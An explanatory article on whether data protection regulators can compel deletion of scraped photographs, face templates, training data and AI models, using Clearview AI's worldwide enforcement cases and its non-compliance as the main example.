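# Can regulators force the deletion of data and models built from scraped content?

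## What do scrapers collect, and what do they build from it?

Scraping is the automated copying of website content in bulk. Search engines and web archives have always depended on it, and newer businesses that run face search engines or develop foundation models do too. A face search engine takes a photograph of a face and returns matching images found on the web. The best known is Clearview AI, a US company that sells searches to police forces and security agencies. A foundation model, such as one behind a chatbot, is a large AI model that a developer trains on very broad data and then adapts to many uses. Both kinds of company generally did not ask permission from the people whose pictures and words they copied.

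Many countries, and some provinces, have a data protection authority, an independent public body that enforces privacy law. Several of these authorities have told Clearview to erase the data it took. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), and the two sides are still in litigation. Clearview now also argues that a data deletion order could end its business, as Burt (2026) reported in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. Companies often make such claims in litigation, and whether this one is true depends on exactly what Clearview would have to delete. Answering that requires some knowledge of how the product works.

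### One photograph in a face search engine

Suppose a running club's public page shows a photo of a woman finishing a race, with her name in the caption. The First-tier Tribunal's *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023), the first decision in the British case, describes in detail what may happen next. On appeal, the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) set that decision aside on a question of jurisdiction, but the description of Clearview's system is still useful. It rests mostly on the evidence of Clearview's general counsel, a lawyer with no IT qualifications, whom the regulator's barrister cross-examined.

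A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, reaches the club's page and copies the picture. Unlike an ordinary search engine's crawler, it does not save the whole page. With the picture it collects metadata: the page address, any caption or hover text, the file's dimensions, a checksum (a digital fingerprint of the file) and, if the picture comes from social media, the profile's link, name and description. It also takes whatever the camera wrote into the file, such as the date and time. The location is usually missing because social media platforms tend to remove it during upload. Clearview's chief executive estimated in 2020 that 10% of its images carried a location; when the company searched 3 billion of them in January 2022, it found a location in 2%.

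Clearview's system discards pictures that show no face. A password keeps the crawlers out, but a robots.txt file, the standard notice asking crawlers to stay away, is less effective. Clearview's own open-web crawler obeys these files, but the tribunal found that the single-site scrapers run by outside contractors do not. Clearview had told Canadian investigators simply that its crawler respected such files, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021).

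Next, a neural network (a program that uses numbers learned from examples instead of hand-written rules) turns the woman's face into a face template, also called a face vector. This is a list of numbers used to compare faces. The Canadian regulators reported that Clearview's templates have 512 numbers each. The network is trained to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person and very different lists for pictures of strangers. Clearview puts the photograph in a cloud store, the metadata in one database and the template in another, and links the three with a shared identifier it calls a "blob ID".

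Months later an investigator uploads a photograph of an unknown woman. The same network computes a template for it, and the system looks for the stored templates nearest to the new one. A standard measure of nearness is cosine similarity. For two templates *a* and *b* it is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*₅₁₂*b*₅₁₂) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *a*. A value near 1 means that the two lists point in almost the same direction, so the faces are probably the same. Checking every template this way would be slow. Clearview therefore stores similar templates near one another and searches only a small part of the collection, a method its research chief, Terence Liu, explained in Biometric Update's *How Clearview developed its method for fast search*. Liu said the problem became a matter for research once the database passed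 a billion images. It held over 20 billion by October 2022, growing by an estimated 75 million a day, and the company now advertises more than 70 billion on Biometric Update's *Clearview AI* page.

The investigator sees up to 120 thumbnails in order of similarity, each with a green or amber circle. The system does not give a percentage or identify two pictures as the same person. If no stored face is similar enough, it returns nothing. In this case the results include the race photograph and its page address, and the investigator opens the page and finds the woman's name. The tribunal concluded from examples of real searches that a client could also work out a person's partner, occupation, associates and whereabouts, though often only by visiting the source pages. Clearview is now testing a way to shorten that work. *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* (Lacsina, September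 2026) describes an experimental tool that extends a face match into a search for possible addresses, employers, aliases and social accounts.

### What an order could name

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR, is the main source of the legal terms used here. The UK keeps a near-identical version, the UK GDPR. Under both, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The race photograph qualifies even without the caption, since somebody could identify the woman from it. Biometric data is a narrower category of personal data that results from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. A template computed to tell one face from all others is biometric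 data, but a snapshot does not qualify merely because it shows a face. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, and so carries most of the legal duties. Clearview is the controller for the search database.

The copied photographs and their metadata are the obvious target for a deletion order. They are ordinary records, and the company can delete one without affecting the others, provided it can find the right one.

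The templates are records too, one per face, but an order has to name them separately. If Clearview deleted only the photographs, a search could still match the woman's template and lead, through the shared identifier, to the address of the club's page. If it deleted only the templates, the network could compute them again from the photographs. The Canadian regulators treated making templates as a distinct step beyond collecting photographs, and they recommended that Clearview delete both the photographs and the templates of individuals in Canada. Even then, the original photograph would remain on the club's website, where a crawler may find it again.

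Clearview trained its recognition network on a collection separate from the search database. The collection held 70 million web images in 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview patent on method for scaling biometric training dataset gets US notice*. Engineers sorted the images by person, with about five pictures of each as the useful minimum. Each improved network then picked out more difficult pictures of the same people, such as blurred ones or odd angles, which went into the set for the next round of training. Hoan Ton-That, the chief executive at the time, said that there was "no personally-identifiable information in the training sets". That is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's definition of personal data, because the set groups photographs by whose face is in them. He had a stronger basis for saying that the company's 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union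 covered the sale of access to the image database but not training data.

The network itself contains no entry for the woman or anyone else, so there is nothing to look up and erase. Yet it may be the most valuable item on the list. The tribunal found that Clearview's templates do not work in any other system, so deleting the network would make every template in the database unusable. The company would have to train a replacement and run it over billions of photographs again.

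Customers also hold search results, which they can download as images or export as a PDF to share within their agency. Clearview can delete the search history and uploaded pictures on its own servers, although it has set up the system so that its staff cannot view them. It cannot delete copies in a police force's case files. Article 19 of the GDPR obliges a controller to tell recipients that it has erased data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but does not oblige it to make them erase their copies.

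### The same question for a foundation model

The running club's page might also carry a written race report. Many developers get text like this from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived large parts of the web for more than a decade and lets anyone download the archive. The New York Times said in its lawsuit against OpenAI that Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, according to Press Gazette. Publishers have demanded that Common Crawl stop scraping their sites and delete their work.

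This archive is the raw corpus, and deleting pages from it has proved difficult even though each is a separate record. Common Crawl says it responds promptly to removal requests but cannot edit its archive files after publication because their format is immutable. The Atlantic's reporter, Alex Reisner, found no file with a modification date later than 2016, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Articles that publishers had asked to have removed were still there. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, told Reisner of the format, "You can't delete anything from it", but denied that the organisation had lied to anyone. The obstacle seems to be a design choice, since an archivist can replace a file with a new one that omits the page, though this requires copying everything else across and correcting the indexes. Archivists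 cannot, however, recall copies that developers have already downloaded.

Before training a model, a developer removes duplicates, spam and unwanted material from the raw corpus, then mixes the rest with other sources to make a filtered training set. The developer can delete individual documents from this set too, if it kept the page addresses or can find the text by searching. But deleting them only affects models trained afterwards.

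The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and they are where record-by-record deletion breaks down. Training shows the model a small batch of examples at a time and adjusts the weights a little after each:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η* ∇*L*(*w*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

Here *w*ₜ is all the weights at step *t*, *x*ₜ is the batch, *L* measures the model's error on that batch, ∇*L* is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and *η* is the size of the step. Suppose the race report is in batch 1,000. It changes a huge number of weights, which other examples have also shaped. Every later adjustment starts from the weights that batch 1,000 left behind, so the report slightly alters the effect of everything that follows. Subtracting its own adjustment at the end would not undo this. A model may sometimes retain a passage so fully that a user can extract it, which researchers call memorisation,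 but even then the passage is not stored as a row in a table.

Achille, Kearns and colleagues, who worked at Amazon's cloud business, reached the same conclusion in *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023). They argued that "just delete the data" is not a viable strategy because it is so hard to tell how any one piece of data affected a large model. The sure method is to retrain from the start without the data. They ruled that out for routine use because it is expensive and because a retrained model behaves a little differently even when the data are the same, which can break other software that relies on it. A developer who plans ahead can divide the data and train a separate small model on each part, then drop or retrain only the model trained on the race report, although the combined system usually performs worse than a single model trained on everything.

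The recognition network in a face search engine has weights too, and everything in the last two paragraphs applies to it.

Finally, developers build new models from the first one. They may tune a copy of the weights on further data, for instance to make a medical assistant. Or they may distil the model, which means training a new and often smaller model on the first one's outputs. A tuned copy keeps the original weights, slightly changed, but a distilled model may never have processed the race report. Achille and colleagues discussed doing this deliberately, using data generated by one model as a "clean room" between the original data and the next model. They conceded that the generated data keep a computational relationship with the original. The method worked badly at the time. An image classifier trained only on generated flower pictures reached 52% accuracy, against 96% for one trained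 on the real pictures. Developers have since made training on model outputs routine, so whether an order against one model should extend to the models derived from it is now a practical question.

The table sets out what each item would require.

| Item | Can the company remove one person's record? | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Copied photographs and metadata | Yes, once it finds them | The templates, and the original web page |
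| Face templates | Yes | Photographs from which the network can compute them again |
| Recognition network | No | The training images, from which the company can build another |
| Results held by customers | Only the customer can | Copies the customer has passed on |
| Raw text or image corpus | Yes, by rewriting archive files | Copies that others have downloaded |
| Filtered training set | Yes, if it can trace the entry | Models already trained |
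| Foundation model weights | No, unless it trained the model in separable parts | Tuned and distilled models |
| Tuned and distilled models | No | Copies in other hands |

### Three remedies

A deletion order is a regulator's binding instruction to erase data, with or without a fine. It works well on anything stored as records, such as photographs, templates and training documents, as long as the company receiving the order holds them.

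Algorithmic disgorgement, or model deletion, is a remedy that requires a company to delete unlawfully obtained data and the models or other products made from them. It covers the recognition network and the weights, and it can cover tuned or distilled models if the order names them. Deleting the models also destroys whatever they learned from lawful data.

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen data. It is exact if the result equals a model retrained without that data, and approximate if it only comes close. It aims to remove the influence of particular records from the weights while keeping the rest of the model in use. Deleting the stored copies of those records requires a separate order.

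Regulators generally use "model disgorgement" to mean deleting the model, but Achille and colleagues use it for any method of removing the effects of data, including unlearning.

Companies often offer output suppression, a milder remedy than deletion. Filters stop a model or search engine from showing certain information, but the data or weights stay the same. After the 2022 settlement, Clearview blocked searches of the photographs in its database whose location data placed them in Illinois. A blocked photograph is still on the server, and the company can unblock it.

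## Why is face scraping unlawful, and who can order deletion?

The American settlement only made Clearview block some searches, but European regulators have demanded deletion because, in their view, the company never had a right to hold the photographs. The French data protection authority (CNIL) sets out this argument thoroughly in its *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning Clearview AI* (2022). Clearview filed no defence and sent nobody to the hearing, so no opponent tested the argument.

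### The case under the GDPR

Article 6 of the GDPR allows a company to process personal data only if it has one of six lawful bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, somebody's vital interests, a public task, or the legitimate interests of the company or someone else. The runner in the race photograph never consented and has no contract with Clearview. The CNIL found that legal obligation, vital interests and public task did not apply either. Police forces may use the search engine, but Clearview runs it for profit. The only remaining basis is legitimate interests.

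Article 9 adds a second requirement for the face template. It forbids processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely, unless one of its listed exceptions applies. Clearview therefore needs a lawful basis for both the photograph and the template, plus an exception for the template. The Austrian authority found breaches of Articles 6 and 9, according to *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The CNIL did not list Article 9 among the breaches, but under Article 6 it cited the templates as one reason the processing was so intrusive.

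Under Article 14, a company that gets personal data from somewhere other than the person must also tell her what it holds and why, normally within a month. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can publish the information instead. The Dutch authority found that Clearview had not met this duty, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024).

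Someone who finds out anyway can ask for a copy of her data under Article 15 and for its erasure under Article 17. One French complainant had to send Clearview seven letters over more than four months to get an answer, which consisted of her search results and a link to the privacy policy. That policy allowed two requests a year and covered only data collected in the previous twelve months, although the CNIL saw no sign that Clearview deleted data after that period. Clearview did not reply to a request for erasure. The CNIL concluded that Clearview had no ground for refusing, because it had no lawful basis for processing the data and Article 17 requires a company to erase data it has processed unlawfully.

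### Why the two main defences failed

A company that relies on legitimate interests must pass a balancing test. It needs a genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the rights and interests of the people affected must not outweigh it. The CNIL was willing to assume that Clearview's economic interest counted, and decided the case on the balance of interests. Besides the templates, it weighed what the collected pages may reveal about a person's tastes, politics or religion, and the several million people likely to be affected in France alone. It also considered what those people could reasonably expect. Someone who posts a holiday picture can expect strangers to look at it, but cannot be expected to foresee that it will feed a face search engine that is closed to the public and that most people have never heard of.

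The Dutch authority used a simpler argument, holding that Clearview's business interests did not qualify as legitimate. That argument looks weaker since October 2024, a few months after the Dutch decision, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the Dutch tennis federation that a commercial interest can be legitimate. The ruling does not affect the French reasoning, which did not depend on this point.

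The other defence is an exception in Article 9 for data that the person has "manifestly made public". The authority held that this requires a deliberate, unequivocal act by the person herself, as the Dutch lawyer Jop Fellinger explains in FLIB's *Dutch DPA fines for GDPR violation*. The running club posted the race photograph, so the runner had not made it public herself. Someone who sets her profile to private has not manifestly made her profile picture public either, even if the platform shows it to everyone.

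This does not settle the case of someone who makes her account public and posts selfies. The authority's own guidance on scraping, published two weeks before the decision, accepted that changing a private default setting to public does make the information public. Fellinger therefore thought the decision hastily reasoned. He pointed to a better answer in the same guidance, taken from EDPB guidelines on police use of face recognition, that posting a picture of your face does not publish the template that software can compute from it. The exception would cover the template only if you had deliberately published that too, which hardly anyone does. EDPB guidelines do not bind courts, and a judge might find this reading too strict, but it fits the GDPR's distinction between a snapshot and a template.

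### Who can order deletion

Article 58(2) of the GDPR gives every data protection authority in the EU the same corrective powers. An authority can order a company to bring its processing into line with the law, in a specified way and by a specified date. It can restrict or ban the processing, and it can order erasure and notice to recipients under Article 19. It can also impose a fine, alongside these measures or instead of them. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National law sets the penalty payments for ignoring an order, which in France can reach €100,000 a day.

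How much data an order covers depends on which powers the authority uses. The Italian authority banned Clearview from further collecting and processing data about people in Italy, and ordered it to erase the data it already had, including biometric data, and to appoint a representative in the EU, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition*. It also fined the company. The Austrian authority ordered Clearview to erase only the data of the one person who had complained. The privacy group noyb pressed for a ban on the processing, and in January 2025 an Austrian court told the authority to decide again whether to impose one.

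The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled in *Case C‑46/23* (2024) that a data protection authority can order erasure even when the people concerned have not asked for it, which had previously been uncertain. The case began in 2020, when the council of Újpest, a district of Budapest, set up a support payment for residents hit by the pandemic. To check who qualified, the council obtained identity data and social security numbers from the Hungarian treasury and a government office, and put them in a database. The Hungarian data protection authority found that the council had not properly informed the people concerned, and ordered it to erase the data of those who were eligible but had never applied. The council objected that erasure is an individual right and that no one had exercised it. Hungary's Supreme Court had taken the same view in earlier proceedings, but the Constitutional Court overruled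 it.

The Court of Justice sided with the authority. Under Article 58(2), the power to order compliance with a person's request depends on there being a request, but the powers to order compliance with the GDPR and to order erasure have no such condition. The judges also relied on the wording of Article 17, which says a person has the right to obtain erasure "and" the company has an obligation to erase. They read these as two independent rules, so the obligation exists even if nobody asks. It makes no difference whether the data came from the person or from somewhere else.

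The Hungarian court that referred the case had reasonably objected that some people might want the council to keep their data, in which case the authority would be exercising their right against their wishes. The CJEU gave more weight to people who do not know that anyone holds their data and so cannot ask for its erasure. If erasure depended on requests, a company could keep unlawfully processing the data of everyone who did not ask, which for a face search engine is nearly everyone in the database. The Italian and French orders had already covered people who had not complained, and the judgment gave such orders firm legal support.

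Regulators' powers vary more outside the EU. Britain's ICO can require erasure through an enforcement notice. Canada's federal commissioner can only make recommendations, while the commissioners of Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia can issue binding orders (Samra and Talha, *Alberta Court Clarifies Consent and Publicly Available Information in Clearview AI Decision*). This is why the 2021 joint investigation ended in recommendations and the deletion orders came later from the provinces. Australia's commissioner can issue a determination requiring a company to stop a practice and remedy the harm, but must go to the Federal Court to enforce it.

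### The AI Act's ban

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited selling, putting into service or using an AI system that creates or expands a face recognition database through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a tool that indiscriminately takes faces from social media to build a database of several billion images, a description that could also fit Clearview.

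The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban on untargeted face scraping has no balancing test and no exception for the police, but its scope is narrow. "Untargeted" means taking as much as possible without focusing on particular people, so the ban doesn't cover collecting pictures of a known suspect. It also doesn't cover scraping with tools that use no AI, or harvesting faces to train a model that generates pictures of fictitious people, though the GDPR and copyright law still apply to that harvesting. Much of this detail comes from European Commission guidelines, which the Commission notes are non-binding.

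The wording of Article 5(1)(e) does not require anyone to destroy an existing database, so a regulator that wants one erased still has to use the GDPR. The ban covers tools that create or expand a database, and the Future of Privacy Forum sees a possible gap for police forces that keep using one built earlier. The ban also leaves open whether European police may use a database built abroad.

Authorities designated by each member state enforce the ban, and the European Data Protection Supervisor enforces it for the EU's own institutions. They have had the power to fine since 2 August 2025, according to the opening post of the Future of Privacy Forum's series, with a maximum of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026, but these concern general-purpose models, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement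 Phase Begins* (2026) explains, and do not cover face databases. No fine or order under Article 5(1)(e) appears to have become public by early December 2026. The cases cited in the Forum's analysis of the ban are all GDPR decisions from 2022 to 2024.

### "The photographs are already public"

Clearview's most intuitive argument is that it copies only what anyone can see. European authorities give this a little weight. The CNIL held that personal data remains personal data after publication, and that there is no general permission to reuse it. Publication may help a company's case if people published with further use in mind, for instance to make information available for research. But Clearview does more than copy public photographs, because it also provides a quick way to get from a stranger's face to a name. It also stores its copies indefinitely, so a runner who gets a club to take down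 a race photograph may still be in Clearview's database.

Search engines also copy public pages without asking, which makes it harder to explain why face scraping is unlawful. Under the GDPR, search engines can argue that the balance of interests is different for them. Canadian provincial law gives them less room to make that argument. British Columbia's Personal Information Protection Act requires consent to collect personal information unless an exemption applies, and one exemption covers publications available to the public, "including a magazine, book or newspaper". Clearview argued that the whole open web counts as such a publication.

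In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), the Court of Appeal for British Columbia rejected that reading and dismissed the company's appeal. Justice Iyer, writing for all three judges, reasoned that anything added to such a list must be of the same kind. A newspaper's authors create most of its content, whereas most of a social network's content comes from its users. The neighbouring exemptions are also narrow, covering sources such as official registries and telephone directories that people can ask to be removed from. The judges treated privacy as a quasi-constitutional right, so they accepted that exceptions should be narrow.

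They also upheld the commissioner's finding that Clearview lacked a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, which the Act requires in addition to consent. People had posted their pictures for unrelated reasons, and the search engine exposed them to misidentification and data breaches even though the vast majority would never be connected to a crime. Clearview kept collecting after Google, Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and LinkedIn told it to stop.

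Nine months earlier, an Alberta court had reached a different result on a very similar law. Justice Feasby of the Court of King's Bench agreed that the commissioner could reasonably limit "publication" to things like magazines and newspapers, as the law firm McCarthy Tétrault explains. But under that narrow reading, the law forbids anyone to collect almost everything on the web without consent. The court held that this unjustifiably infringed freedom of expression under section 2(b) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The Canadian lawyer Sookman (2025) reads the judgment as leaving search engines free to use what people make public about themselves online. According to the law firm Dentons, scraping by a bot can have Charter protection when it is part of a process that conveys meaning.

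The two judgments conflict less than their outcomes suggest. In British Columbia, Clearview used the Charter only to help interpret the exemption. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia said the Charter can be used that way only where a provision is ambiguous, and found that the commissioner had not considered this one ambiguous. It did not decide whether the consent rule itself violates free expression, so a company could still raise that question there. Dentons stresses that, after the Alberta judgment, a scraper's purpose must still be reasonable, and Clearview lost in British Columbia partly on that point.

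The Alberta ruling comes from a trial court, so it does not bind judges in other provinces. The Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface* compares the Canadian cases, including the 2026 appeal judgment, but mentions no appeal ruling from Alberta and no decision yet on Clearview's challenge in Quebec.

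## What have regulators ordered Clearview AI to do, and has it complied?

Authorities have issued at least ten orders, including Quebec's, telling Clearview to erase data or stop processing it. Australia issued the earliest in the table below in October 2021, and the Netherlands announced the latest in September 2024. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a payment from Clearview or confirmed that the company erased everything an order covered.

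Clearview has faced so many orders partly because it has no office in the EU. Every data protection authority there can therefore act against it, but each can fine it only on behalf of people in its own country, as heise online's *Clearview* explains. Regulators in four EU countries have fined the company over essentially the same database.

| Authority and date | Fine | What Clearview had to delete, and by when | Position in December 2026 |
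|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, joint investigation, February 2021 | None | Photographs and templates of people in Canada (a recommendation) | Clearview had already left the market but rejected the findings |
| Australia, October 2021 | None | Photographs and templates collected from people in Australia, within 90 days | Clearview dropped its appeal in 2023; the regulator stopped pursuing the case in 2024 |
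| British Columbia, December 2021 | None | Photographs and templates of people in the province, using "best efforts" | The province's Court of Appeal upheld the order in 2026 |
| Alberta, December 2021 | None | Photographs and templates of people in the province | A court ruled in 2025 that the consent rule behind the order infringed free expression |
| Quebec, December 2021 | None | Photographs and templates of people in the province | Clearview's court challenge is undecided |
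| Italy, February 2022 | €20 million | All data about people in Italy, including biometric data | No known payment or deletion |
| United Kingdom, May 2022 | £7,552,800 | Data of UK residents, within six months of the end of the appeal period | Under appeal, so nothing is due yet |
| Greece, July 2022 | €20 million | Data of people in Greece | No known payment or deletion; the consulate could not deliver the notice |
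| France, October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in April 2023 for delay | Data of people living in France, within two months, then €100,000 for each day of delay | No known payment; Clearview sent no proof of deletion |
| Austria, May 2023 | None | Data of one complainant | A court told the authority in January 2025 to reconsider a wider ban |
| Netherlands, announced September 2024 | €30.5 million | An order to end the continuing violations, with penalty payments of just over €5 million | No known payment |

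The Austrian order is by far the narrowest, since it protects only one complainant. The authority also told Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU, according to IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing*. Felix Mikolasch, a lawyer at noyb, pointed out that the same reasoning probably applied to everyone else in Austria, but the authority did not order Clearview to delete their data.

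It is less clear whether the Dutch order requires deletion. Solomon, a Greek newsroom, counts it as a deletion order, while Biometric Update describes an order to end "the still ongoing violations". In practice, ending the violations may require deletion, since a company with no lawful basis for holding a database can hardly keep it. The Dutch authority also banned the use of Clearview in the Netherlands and warned companies that work with it of "hefty fines", as Fortune (2024) reported.

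### France

France is the clearest test of whether an order works. The CNIL issued a warning, a fine, a deletion order and a daily penalty in turn, and Clearview never defended itself. Unlike in Britain, no pending case in France could explain a failure to delete the data.

On 26 November 2021 the CNIL gave Clearview formal notice to stop collecting and using photographs of people in France without a lawful basis, and to deal properly with requests for access and erasure. A formal notice is a final warning with a deadline, and a company that complies normally avoids a fine. The CNIL published the notice in December. Clearview had two months to comply but did not reply.

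The CNIL's restricted committee, which decides on sanctions, fined Clearview €20 million on 17 October 2022, the legal maximum for a company with a worldwide turnover of €500 million or less. It also ordered Clearview to stop collecting data about people living in France without a legal basis, and to delete what it already had. Clearview had two months to comply, after which it would owe €100,000 for each day of delay.

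Clearview responded this time, but to journalists. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told the news agency AFP that the company had no clients or premises in France, according to SecurityWeek (see also Biometric Update, *Clearview denies jurisdiction of French regulator in response to €20M fine*). He also argued that deleting French residents' data was impossible because nobody can tell from a public photograph whether a person is a French citizen. The order covered people who live in France, whatever their citizenship, but a photograph seldom shows where someone lives either, so his objection still raises a practical problem.

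In April 2023 (the date given by the trade publication Compliance Week), the CNIL demanded €5.2 million from Clearview AI for the delay. IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI* reports that the CNIL said the company "did not send any proof of compliance".

The €5.2 million the CNIL claimed equals 52 days at the full rate of €100,000 a day. If the two-month deadline ran from the date of the decision, it had passed more than 100 days before the April claim, so the CNIL claimed at most about half of what it could have. At the full rate, the total would have been over €140 million by December 2026, but the CNIL does not appear to have made a second demand. A daily penalty puts pressure on a company that expects to pay eventually, because delay increases the bill, but Clearview had given no sign that it would pay even the first €20 million.

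### Unpaid fines and undelivered letters

The best evidence about payment comes from an investigation by Solomon and the Italian newsroom IrpiMedia, reported in April 2025 in Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025). The reporters found that Clearview had not paid any of its European fines and did not appear to have deleted European data. They had emails from the Greek data protection and tax authorities, a consular document and interviews with officials, some of them anonymous. Clearview did not answer their questions and ignored one reporter's formal request to know what data it held about them.

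The four EU fines come to €90.5 million, and the French penalty for delay raises the total to €95.7 million. The British penalty, which the ICO valued at €9 million at the time, would take it to almost €105 million. *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová's Czech account of the case, gives a similar total of €107 million. Solomon put Clearview's reported US government contracts at $9 million. Those contracts are not its whole income, which it has declined to disclose to the ICO, but the fines are very large for a company of this kind.

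The Greek data protection authority had difficulty even delivering its decision, which it sent through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, where Clearview lists its legal address. An internal consular document from September 2024, more than two years after the fine, recorded that "no representative showed up to receive it". The Greek tax authority normally collects such fines, but the data protection authority told Solomon that it could not start that process because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe.

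Italy also tried to reach Clearview through the Italian consulate in New York but received no reply. In 2024 the Italian authority consulted the office that acts as the state's lawyer, which recommended hiring an American law firm. The GDPR requires companies like Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU, partly to give regulators someone to contact. Italy and Austria both ordered Clearview to appoint one, and Solomon found that it never did.

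Some Greek officials had expected this result. One with direct knowledge of the case called the approach "name and shame" and told Solomon, "We don't expect to get the payment." Two sources said the authority had considered a formal reprimand but chose the maximum fine to show how seriously it took the breaches. The fine may have worked as a public statement, but it is weaker evidence that anyone expected the deletion order to be carried out, since both depended on Clearview's compliance.

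Clearview has responded to some authorities. In Italy, according to Computer Weekly, it argued that it offered no services there and blocked access from Italian internet addresses. It has hired lawyers to fight regulators in Australia, Canada and Britain. When the Dutch fine became public, its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, replied that the company has no place of business or customers in the EU.

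### Britain's order is on hold

Britain's order sets the clearest timetable, but its deadlines have not started. The enforcement notice gave Clearview three months from the end of the appeal period to stop collecting and using UK residents' data, and six months to delete it, according to Clifford Chance's *Clearview AI appeals the ICO's monetary penalty notice* (2023). Clearview appealed in June 2022 and does not have to obey the enforcement notice or the monetary penalty notice until the appeal is decided. Britain is therefore not among the countries whose final orders Clearview has disobeyed.

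The notice also barred Clearview from offering the service to UK customers. Before resuming any forbidden activity, the company would have to assess the risks to people's data and send the ICO the results (Willkie, 2022).

The ICO announced in November 2021 that it intended to fine Clearview just over £17 million, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, but the final fine was less than half that. According to its *Monetary Penalty Notice* (2022), the ICO started from the seriousness of the breach and chose a figure just below the middle of the available range. It could not base the fine on Clearview's profits because the company refused to disclose its turnover. Clearview had also said it could not tell how many pictures of UK residents it held.

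The Court of Appeal heard three days of argument from 19 October 2026 on whether the ICO had the power to issue the notices, as Rijo reported in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026). It does not appear to have published a judgment by early December. If Clearview wins on jurisdiction, both notices are likely to be overturned. If it loses, the Upper Tribunal has instructed the First-tier Tribunal to decide the rest of the appeal, including whether Clearview broke the law at all. Deletion could therefore still be some way off, more than four years after the ICO ordered it.

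### Australia stopped pursuing the case

Australia's regulator investigated Clearview jointly with the ICO but reached its decision first. In October 2021 it ordered Clearview to stop collecting photographs and templates from people in Australia and to destroy within 90 days those it already had. Clearview asked a tribunal to review the decision but withdrew in August 2023, which left the original determination in force.

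A year later Carly Kind, the privacy commissioner, announced that further action against Clearview was not warranted, citing her office's earlier investigation, investigations in other countries and a class action in the United States. In her statement, she did not say that Clearview had destroyed the Australian data. She called the company's practices troubling and said they were becoming more common as companies raced to develop generative AI.

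Only the Federal Court can enforce a determination, so the regulator's decision not to pursue Clearview further meant that no judge would examine whether the company had complied. A company that had waited without complying would have got the same result. Still, a regulator with a limited budget may reasonably decide that a new case would do more good than continuing an old one.

### What Clearview did change

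Clearview left the Canadian market in July 2020, while regulators there were investigating it. According to their joint report of February 2021, it offered to stay away for another two years and to try to limit its collection of pictures it could identify as Canadian, and asked them to suspend the investigation. They refused. Leaving the market met one of their three recommendations. The other two, which affected the database, were to stop collecting data from people in Canada and to delete what it had.

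Clearview also left Britain. At least five law enforcement bodies had tried the service there, running about 721 searches, some of them repeats. The ICO was satisfied that Clearview no longer had UK customers and understood that the company had blocked access from UK internet addresses. The ICO accepted that this reduced the risk to people in Britain, but noted that police elsewhere could still search for them. It found no sign that Clearview had deleted any pictures from the database or tried to exclude those of UK residents.

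Clearview once let UK residents ask it to exclude their pictures from searches, and the ICO treated this as partial mitigation. To make the request, a person had to send Clearview another photograph, which the ICO thought would put people off. Clearview had withdrawn the option by the time of the fine.

Clearview's clearest change in response to legal action came in the United States. A 2022 settlement led it to block searches of Illinois photographs, and the First-tier Tribunal recorded that the company also stopped making templates from pictures linked to the state after the settlement. No foreign order is known to have produced a comparable change to how the system collects or processes photographs.

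Much of the evidence of Clearview's good behaviour comes from the company itself. The tribunal accepted that all its clients work in law enforcement or national security, and that it had deactivated other users in May 2020, based on unchallenged evidence from Mulcaire, the company's lawyer. The ICO called no witnesses. Clearview also says it has no EU customers, and Solomon's finding that people in the EU seem to need a VPN (a service that disguises a user's location) to reach the tool gives this some support. In a Hamburg case, Clearview claimed to have deleted certain data after a complaint.

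The evidence that Clearview disobeyed the orders has limits, because its servers are in Virginia and no foreign regulator has reported inspecting them. The ICO relied on the company's answers, its failure to claim any deletions, and the growth of the database. The CNIL found that Clearview had sent no proof of compliance, which is enough to make it liable for the penalty payment but does not establish what is on the servers. Clearview could settle the question by letting an independent auditor inspect them, but it has not announced that it will, and it says most of the orders do not bind it.

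### The database kept growing

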